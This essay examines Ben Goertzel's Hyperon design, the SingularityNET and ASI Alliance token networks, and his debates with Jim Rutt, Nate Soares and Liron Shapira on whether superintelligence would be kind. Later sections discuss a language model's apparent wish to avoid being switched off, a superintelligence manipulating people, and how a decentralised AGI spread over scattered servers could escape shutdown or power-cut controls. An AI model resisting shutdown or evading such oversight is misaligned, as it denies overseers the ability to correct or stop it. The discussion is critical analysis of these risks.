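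Goertzel also pointed out that neural networks are among the oldest ideas in AI. When he taught them in the 1990s, training one with about 30 nodes took three hours. They became impressive once researchers had enough data and computing power, and he bets that logic and evolutionary learning will do the same. The history of neural networks shows that a promising method can look useless for decades, but a method that really is useless would look the same, so we can't tell from that history whether logic is promising.

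### Where evolution comes in

Rutt called evolution his "personal hobby horse" and complained that AI researchers neglect it. Goertzel said his team used it explicitly in OpenCog, with evolutionary algorithms that learned small programs and combined existing concepts into new ones, which the reasoning engine could then check. In 2023 he added that evolution suits Hyperon's programs better than it suits neural networks, because combining parts of two programs works better than combining parts of two networks.

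The other way is implicit in how the system reasons. Suppose PLN picks two important claims, A and B, and infers a new claim, C, from them. Goertzel compared this to breeding, with importance as fitness, A and B as the parents, and C as their offspring. Uncertainty in the reasoning acts as a kind of mutation. If C proves important, PLN is more likely to use it in later inferences. He said the mathematics of population genetics would describe the process even though nobody had written an evolutionary algorithm.

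The comparison explains why attention matters so much in the design. If ECAN gives high importance to the wrong claims, the system will reason from poor premises, however good its logic. But inference is much more constrained than biological reproduction, because a rule of inference largely fixes the conclusion once the premises are chosen, while the same parents can have many different offspring. So the comparison gives less reason to expect evolution's inventiveness from PLN than from MOSES, which can try programs that nothing in the AtomSpace implies.

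### Is the hardware good enough?

Rutt doubted that current computers were parallel enough for some of Goertzel's ideas. He was talking about simulating brains and chemistry, where vast numbers of things happen at once. He said that graphics chips (GPUs) do many calculations simultaneously, but mostly simple matrix arithmetic.

Goertzel expected specialised chips for various AI methods within three to five years (2025 to 2027). He was already working on one for OpenCog with the chip designer Rachel St. Clair. It would have a grid of memory units, each with its own processor, to search many parts of the AtomSpace at once. But he said it would suit only parts of the network that stay fairly stable, because moving changing knowledge around the chip is inefficient. This is an awkward limitation for a system built around constantly rewriting itself. By November 2023 he was describing another plan,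 which would translate MeTTa into Rholang, a language that uses many processor cores efficiently, and then into mathematical operations for a different kind of specialised chip.

Rutt also pointed out that GPUs already existed for games when AI researchers discovered them, so any graduate student could experiment with one, but a new chip would have to solve a problem valuable enough to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Goertzel thought searching large, stable graphs was such a problem, since social networks and intelligence agencies both have such graphs.

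### A thousand machines or one

Rutt argued early on for a distributed OpenCog because the developers could spread the old AtomSpace over about five instances at best, and only with great effort. He recalled that he and Goertzel had once estimated that OpenCog would need about 1,000 machines if its theory was right, with a range of 200 to 20,000. Even the top of that range was far below the million or so machines he associated with Google.

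When Rutt asked in November 2023 whether the new AtomSpace had run on 1,000 machines, Goertzel said they had not tried it but he believed it would work. His colleague Andre Senna had built it on two established databases, MongoDB for the contents and Redis for the indexes, so it should scale about as well as they do. Rutt replied that this left the problem of coordinating programs across the machines.

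Spreading a reasoning program across machines may be harder than spreading a database across them. A database mostly has to look things up, but a reasoning program follows one link after another, and each link may lead to a different machine. Fetching something over a network typically takes at least a thousand times as long as fetching it from local memory. Cognitive synergy adds to the traffic because the methods have to share intermediate results as they run. The January 2024 episode touched on a related issue, the need to translate statements of fact into procedures and back in order to scale. This translation is useful because procedures usually run faster, while statements are easier to reason about.

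Linas Vepstas, a longtime OpenCog developer, disagreed with the whole approach. Rutt described his view as being that anything that can't be done on one machine, even the largest on the market, isn't worth doing. Goertzel said this was a little too simple, since Vepstas had himself built a distributed version of the old AtomSpace, but agreed that Vepstas was not yet convinced about Hyperon.

Vepstas's objection is reasonable, because if cognitive synergy works, one would expect two methods together to solve some small problem that neither could solve alone. Goertzel could answer that small neural networks gave little hint of what large ones would do. But researchers could measure neural networks improving as they grew, and comparable measurements would make the case for 1,000 machines much stronger.

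### Two other paths

Hyperon was one of three routes in Goertzel's essay "Three Viable Paths to True AGI", which prompted the 2022 conversation. He thought it was the most likely to succeed first, but wanted all three to get far more funding.

The brain-level path is to simulate a brain in much more biological detail than today's neural networks do. Goertzel emphasised the difficulty of measuring brain activity. Researchers know a lot about how the brain handles sight and sound but little about how it forms abstractions, because no instrument can follow activity closely enough across large areas of the cortex. He hoped to work with the computer scientist Alex Ororbia, whose method of training networks avoids backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network by passing its errors backwards. Goertzel suspected that Ororbia's method would work better with realistic neurons and produce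 networks that generalised from less data.

The chemistry-level path is to let small programs act on each other, as molecules do, and see whether anything intelligent develops. Walter Fontana had tried a version of this decades earlier, with interesting but not spectacular results. Rutt had thought of the idea independently and programmed toy versions, but never had time to see how far it would go. He hoped to evolve the chemistry itself, since a programmer can change its rules in a way that life on Earth could not. Rutt knew from evolutionary computing that how a problem is represented often makes a large difference.

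Goertzel proposed adding an observer, a machine-learning program that could look across, say, 10,000 simulated vats, identify the 100 most promising and use them to restock the worst. Rutt liked this but thought the simulation might still need far more parallel hardware. Goertzel agreed, and said nobody had a good way to estimate how much the observer would help. He also thought Hyperon could run such a simulation as one of its parts and use it as a source of new ideas.

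### Where Hyperon stands

The infrastructure has advanced since the 2023 conversation. In *Decentralized AI Is the Future*, an undated UX Magazine interview, Goertzel said that his team was emerging from a couple of years of building tools. It now had a massively distributed AtomSpace and, within the previous month and a half, had acquired a fast compiler for MeTTa. If these tools work as he described, lack of scale is much less of an obstacle to testing his theory than it was in 2023.

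More recent plans combine Hyperon with LLM-based agents. Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw*, a machine-written summary of a video, describes a system in two versions. The first uses several LLMs to automate research work in areas such as quantitative finance, with Hyperon providing a common interface to the different tools. PLN and MOSES would work together on a shared AtomSpace only in the second version, so if the summary is accurate, the first could succeed commercially without testing cognitive synergy. Goertzel and Shapira also discussed a related system, OmegaClaw, in Shapira's *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira* as an example of alignment in practice, which is a separate question from whether the design produces general intelligence.

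A faster compiler and a larger store make Goertzel's theory easier to test, but they are not evidence that it is right. The most informative experiment would run the same methods on the same problems with the same computing power, once with access to each other's unfinished work and once with clean interfaces between them. A second experiment would compare Hyperon plus an LLM with an ordinary agent built around the same LLM. If Hyperon did better on unfamiliar problems in both experiments, Goertzel would have good evidence that the hub matters.

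## Decentralised AI and the case for a benevolent AGI

Goertzel wants many people in many countries to run the first AGI, rather than one company or government, and he expects the superintelligence that follows to be kind. His case, as he has made it to Rutt over the years, has five parts:

1. AGI will take much of its character from the work AI does now.
2. Network effects concentrate AI in a few companies and governments, which choose that work.
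3. An open network can win a real share of AI from them.
4. A superintelligence will probably be good.
5. Without AGI, humanity may well ruin itself anyway.

### What AI is for

In July 2019 Goertzel said on The Jim Rutt Show that the world mostly used AI for "selling, spying, killing and gambling", meaning advertising, surveillance, weapons and finance. He wanted these uses to make up a smaller share of the total, not to disappear, and wanted more AI to teach, cure diseases, do science, help old people and make art. He said this would do good straight away. His second reason, which he called more speculative, was that if today's narrow AIs grow into AGI, he would like the AGI to start out in compassionate and creative work.

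It is speculative because what a system does may differ from what it comes to care about. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the problem to Rutt in *EP 327* (October 2025). Natural selection in effect trained humans to pass on their genes, but they came to want sex and tasty food, and once they were clever enough they invented birth control and Oreos. An AI trained to teach children might likewise end up wanting something that merely correlated with good teaching. By the same reasoning, an AI that sells advertising would not necessarily turn out greedy.

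The mix of uses has also changed since 2019. The most capable systems are now general assistants that people use for programming, writing and study, and the large companies Goertzel worried about built them. His point about who directs and profits from AI is stronger than his point about its character.

### Why a few organisations lead

Goertzel worries about a feedback loop in which an organisation that succeeds early with AI gets money and data, uses them to build better AI, and then gets more of both. He said IBM had fallen behind despite its good researchers because it sold AI in markets without this loop. He does not blame the concentration of AI on bad people. He thinks Google's founders want to do good, but a public company has to do good as a side effect of making money for shareholders, and Google makes its money from advertising. He also thinks the Chinese government sincerely believes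 that surveillance serves the public.

The loop is less decisive than it looked in 2019. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 211* (November 2023), Rutt and Goertzel puzzled over why Google's chatbot, Bard, was so much worse than OpenAI's GPT-4, even though Google had invented the transformer and had more money and more experts. Goertzel's explanation was that a model like GPT-4 needs many small adjustments, which a team learns to make only through repeated experiments. He suspected that the founders of Anthropic, who came from OpenAI, had taken some of this knowledge with them. So a newcomer can overtake a giant, but these newcomers were companies with billions of dollars. That still leaves a few companies in control of AI, and it makes things harder for an open project with little money than network effects alone would.

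### An economy of AI programs

SingularityNET is Goertzel's attempt to build an alternative. A developer puts an AI program online, on any computer, and connects it to the network. A customer who needs a job done sends out a request, finds programs that offer to do it, and pays one of them in tokens. The customer can be another AI program. A program that answers questions about foreign-language lectures, for example, could pay one program to transcribe a recording and another to translate it. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, lets customers and programs deal with each other without a central controller.

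SingularityNET is much more loosely integrated than OpenCog, where the methods work on each other's unfinished results. Its programs can share their internal state, but they only have to exchange requests and answers. Goertzel adapted Minsky's phrase "society of mind" into "economy of minds". Payments are supposed to be part of the network's reasoning, because they indicate which programs contributed to a useful result. He hopes that a large enough population of such programs will show intelligence that none of their authors designed.

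But payments reflect what customers will pay for, and nothing in this design steers the money towards medicine or teaching. SingularityNET's first big commercial push was into finance, with products for hedging and assessing credit risk, which fall under "gambling" in Goertzel's own list.

### Reaching critical mass

SingularityNET is a two-sided market, in which good AI programs attract customers and customers attract developers. Such a market can grow very fast once it gets going, and Goertzel hoped to use this feedback to compete with the big companies, which use it too. But the same feedback works against a market with few customers and developers, and Rutt asked how SingularityNET would reach critical mass.

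Goertzel planned to build demand first. A for-profit spin-off, Singularity Studio, would sell software to large financial firms. The software would use AI programs in the network, and part of each licence fee would be converted into tokens to pay for their use. An accelerator called X-Lab would support smaller companies building on the network. In the meantime, SingularityNET's own developers would supply most of the AI. He expected outside developers to join later, partly for money and partly for the project's political appeal, because the money alone would not be enough for quite a while.

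Rutt found the vision "astounding" and especially liked that the big companies would not control it. He called it an experiment worth trying, but said nobody knew whether it would reach critical mass, or whether the token would add value or get in the way.

The doubt about the token is serious. A bank that wants a risk model can pay for it in dollars, and a currency whose price swings from week to week makes budgeting harder. In the token's favour, a program can hold and spend tokens without a bank account, and selling tokens can finance years of research that has no product yet. Ocean Protocol's Trent McConaghy considers this financing a major advantage, but it is more a reason for a project to issue a token than for a customer to use one.

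### The merger and what came of it

In 2024 SingularityNET, Ocean Protocol and Fetch.ai, a network for software agents, combined their tokens under the name Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, with Goertzel as chief executive. When he and McConaghy discussed the alliance on The Jim Rutt Show that October, Rutt put the combined value of the tokens at about $4.2 billion. The organisations stayed separate, which Rutt compared to three companies combining their shares but not their businesses.

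A larger token would be easier to trade and more visible to investors. Goertzel also hoped it would give the groups a reason to cooperate. He and McConaghy had talked for years about working together, but little had happened because each was busy with his own project. The members soon voted to add CUDOS, which provides decentralised computing hardware.

The alliance did not stay intact for long. The Ocean Protocol Foundation left in October 2025, and a public dispute with Fetch over tokens followed. Keeping the organisations separate had avoided the trouble of a corporate merger, but it also made it easier for one of them to leave. Goertzel and Shapira still discussed the alliance and its token economy, among other topics, in their May 2026 debate.

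In the 2024 conversation, Rutt asked how much "real work" the networks did. Goertzel answered that hardly any crypto network, including Bitcoin and Ethereum, had much use outside decentralised finance, meaning services for trading and lending cryptocurrency. Some sound and music apps running on SingularityNET had hundreds of thousands of users, but none was a leading app. McConaghy said Ocean's prediction service, Predictoor, handled about $100 million a month. Its main use at the time was forecasting whether cryptocurrency prices would rise or fall in the next five minutes.

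Rutt refused to count finance as real work, partly as a joke, since he had spent much of his career building technology for it. McConaghy objected that people in Argentina, where he had paid a hotel bill from a backpack full of cash, use cryptocurrency to escape inflation. This is a fair defence of cryptocurrency, but it is not evidence that anyone needs a decentralised market for AI. Five years after Rutt asked about critical mass, Goertzel had little such evidence to offer.

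SingularityNET also had to compromise on decentralisation. Developers were originally meant to run their programs on their own machines, but most AI developers did not know how to set this up and preferred to pay someone else to do it. So SingularityNET and Fetch were buying servers to host other people's programs. Hosting with them is optional, but if most developers choose it, a few operators will run much of the network.

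### Could it still win, as Linux did?

Goertzel's model for success is Linux, the free operating system, which runs most servers and phones even though it did not destroy Microsoft or Apple. He also said in TWIML AI's *Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?* (2023) that he would prefer AGI to be released in a decentralised way, like Linux or the internet.

Linux is on most phones because Google built Android on it, and Google still largely controls Android. So an open technology can win a huge share of a market while a large company keeps most of the power. Linux was also free to copy and worked well on ordinary machines, whereas Goertzel conceded in 2024 that a decentralised network was still less efficient and harder to use than Amazon's cloud, and that it raised regulatory problems for large companies. A customer who just wanted to process images had no strong reason to choose it.

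Rutt had heard pitches for many distributed social networks and Twitter clones and concluded that none would work because they were slow and hard to search. He thought the alliance could win only if its networks produced something better than the big companies had, and did so first. McConaghy proposed using incentives, as Bitcoin does. It began with one person or team and became an enormous computing network because it pays people to run it. Rutt took this seriously, but he had worked on evolutionary computing for almost 30 years and warned that emergence is hard. He said incentives might produce behaviour as simple as ants eating spilled sugar, but the ants may never build a starship.

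Goertzel replied that ant colonies do have emergence but cannot transform themselves into something new. He agreed that neither SingularityNET nor Fetch had yet shown impressive emergent intelligence. His main plan was instead to build an early AGI with Hyperon and release it on the network, where people would use it because it was better than anything else, as long as the blockchain did not get in the way.

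This is more plausible than waiting for intelligence to emerge from a marketplace, but it changes the argument. In 2019 the open network was supposed to attract users and shape the AI that would grow into AGI, whereas in the newer plan AGI comes first and attracts users to the network. The network then has little influence on what the AGI is like, so the hope for a good one depends on how Goertzel's team designs and teaches it.

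### Would a superintelligence be kind?

The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 330 Worldviews* (January 2026) covers two of Goertzel's reasons for optimism. One is that agents who trust each other work more efficiently. The other is his intuition that consciousness and what he calls the basic ground of being are fundamentally joyful and compassionate.

The point about trust is partly right, because two firms that trust each other spend less on lawyers, auditors and guards, so they can outcompete suspicious rivals. But trust works best between parties who have something to offer each other and could do harm if cheated. A superintelligence might need little from humans and have little to fear from them. A group of superintelligences could also trust each other completely and still treat people badly, just as the members of a cartel can be honest with one another while harming their customers.

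The number of AGIs also matters. Goertzel said in 2024 that if superintelligence comes within weeks of the first human-level AGI, that AGI will become the first superintelligence, because no rival will have time to appear. If it takes two years, superintelligence may come out of competition or cooperation among many AGIs. He expected the step to take anywhere from months to years, so he can't rely on several AGIs of similar ability existing by then.

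Goertzel's feeling that consciousness is compassionate at root is harder to assess. He is a panpsychist, which means he thinks everything has some form of experience. But if consciousness is compassionate at root in everything, that includes tyrants, and it has not made them kind. He would need a reason beyond intuition to think that greater intelligence brings a mind closer to this underlying compassion.

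The standard objection to Goertzel's optimism is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence wants only to make paperclips. It could understand human morality perfectly and use that understanding to manipulate people, because knowing what others value is different from valuing it. Greater intelligence would help it make more paperclips without giving it a reason to want anything else.

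Goertzel told Shapira that the thesis was "dishonest". One reasonable complaint is that people sometimes treat the thesis, which is about which minds are possible, as if it showed which minds are likely. People will build an AGI, train it on human culture and select for behaviour they like, rather than pick it at random from all possible minds. So the thesis does not show that a superintelligence will probably be dangerous, but it does rule out assuming that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be good.

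Those who expect disaster therefore need a second argument, and Soares gave Rutt one. He said a mind could want many things, and few of them involve happy, free people. Training selects for behaviour while the system is still fairly weak, when many different sets of wants can produce the same good behaviour. Those wants may lead to different behaviour only once the system is capable enough to have new options, as birth control gave people the option of sex without reproduction.

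In the Shapira debate, Goertzel argued that alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, is a matter of good parenting. He had similarly told Rutt in 2024 that a young general intelligence needs freedom to experiment where mistakes do little harm, as children have in preschool. But parents can build on the social instincts children are born with, while a machine has such instincts only if somebody manages to put them there.

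In 2019 Goertzel told The Jim Rutt Show that a roughly human body might help an AGI understand and empathise with people, even if it could become intelligent without one. Rutt said he had not thought of that benefit. In 2024 Goertzel added that growing a superintelligence out of a human-like AGI offered a clear potential route to compassion, whereas a very alien mind involved more uncertainty. These precautions are sensible, and they suggest that he does not think compassion comes automatically with intelligence, because if it did, the starting point would hardly matter.

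### The risk of not building it

Goertzel's last argument is that a superintelligence is a better bet than the alternative, even if it isn't certain to be good. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072* (October 2022), he called for much more funding for AGI research and mentioned that some people opposed it because they thought AGI would destroy the world. Rutt brought up Elon Musk's phrase "summoning the demon". Goertzel replied that the demon was already here and that people could see it in the mirror. He thought that without a beneficial AGI to abolish scarcity, the odds were fairly high that humanity would cause its own mass destruction within a few decades, by means that don't require AGI.

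Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases make this a reasonable worry. But survivors of a terrible war could rebuild, while a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. People could also build AGI later and more carefully, so the choice is not only between AGI soon and no AGI ever.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a delay would have to reduce the danger from AGI to be worthwhile. Suppose the chance of ruin without AGI is 30% over 30 years, or about 11% per decade if the risk is constant. Suppose also that an AGI built today would have a 30% chance of causing ruin and would otherwise end all the other dangers. Building it now gives a 70% chance of a good outcome. Waiting ten years means first surviving the decade, with a probability of 89%, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the danger from AGI to below about 21%. On these figures Goertzel's impatience is not absurd, but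 the case for waiting depends on how much safer researchers could make AGI in ten years. Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous now and that the problem is solvable should want to wait, even if they share his pessimism about humanity.

### Openness and the off switch

Hyperon is meant to rewrite its own code, and Goertzel wants that code to be public. This has advantages for safety. Outsiders can look for flaws, and no owner can secretly turn the only AGI into a weapon. If many groups run their own copies, some may be able to detect and resist a copy that goes wrong.

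The published code of a self-modifying AGI shows people only how the system starts, and each copy may be different after it has changed itself. Anyone can remove a safeguard from open code, and nobody can recall the copies. In 2024 Goertzel said that many people in many countries would host an AGI on a decentralised network, and he presented the lack of a single responsible company as a feature. A regulator would then have nobody it could order to switch the AGI off.

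On The Jim Rutt Show in 2023, Goertzel said he was comfortable with open-sourcing Hyperon because making such a system work takes so much accumulated know-how that his team would reach AGI with the code faster than Google could. This is much less reassuring about misuse than about a competitor reaching AGI first, because he also said that others could learn the know-how, though it would take them longer than one might expect.

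So openness mostly protects people from an AGI's owners, but it makes the AGI itself harder to stop. If Goertzel is right that the AGI is likely to be benevolent, concentrated power is the main danger and his network is a good response to it. If he is wrong, decentralisation removes one of the few remaining ways to correct the mistake.

### How hard Rutt pressed

Rutt asked Goertzel nothing about AI safety in 2019, and in 2022 he mentioned it only in the line about the demon, a few minutes before the end. In 2024 he raised the possibility of an AI that is superhuman at beating the stock market, making cheap drones and coordinating them well enough to defeat any army, but can't learn to drive in a week as a teenager can. It would not be an AGI, but it would be extremely dangerous. This is a good challenge to treating AGI as the point where the danger begins. Rutt did not ask how anyone would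 stop such a system on a network with no controller.

Rutt told Soares that he had followed AI risk since 2009, when he argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, about whether a clever machine could persuade people to do harmful things for it. As a phone hacker in the 1970s, Rutt had found people remarkably easy to fool. He signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2025 he became chairman of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, and he acknowledged that its work might hasten a catastrophe if it went badly.

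He also worries about what people will do with AI before it becomes superintelligent, such as crossing Ebola with the common cold. In a June conversation on Clearer Thinking (2023), he discussed bad actors using open-source language tools, as well as spam and misinformation. The same concern about misuse applies to an open-source AGI.

Rutt pushed Soares much harder on safety than he had Goertzel. He questioned whether neural networks are really so opaque, and whether a language model's apparent wish to avoid being switched off is more than imitation of human writing. He thought Soares's main proposal, an international treaty to halt the race to superintelligence, was probably a mistake. He expected it to fail, because companies that hold back lose money to competitors and countries fear losing power to rivals, and to use up attention that other measures need. He also objected that the treaty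 would ban research such as OpenCog. Soares answered that the world restricts uranium enrichment without becoming a tyranny.

Rutt's alternative was a "priesthood of the power supply". Its members would supervise every facility that can generate a megawatt or more, along with the power going into any data centre with more than eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. If they saw something dangerous, they could cut the data centres' connections and then, if necessary, the electricity to a whole region or the world.

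Goertzel's plans would make this difficult. If the 1,000 or so machines that he and Rutt thought OpenCog might need were ordinary servers drawing 500 watts each, together they would use half a megawatt. Their owners could scatter them across dozens of countries without needing a large data centre, and the priesthood could then stop the system only by cutting power to much of the world. Soares had this kind of case in mind when he told Rutt that governments should try to prevent anyone from discovering how to run a superhuman AI on only a thousand processors.
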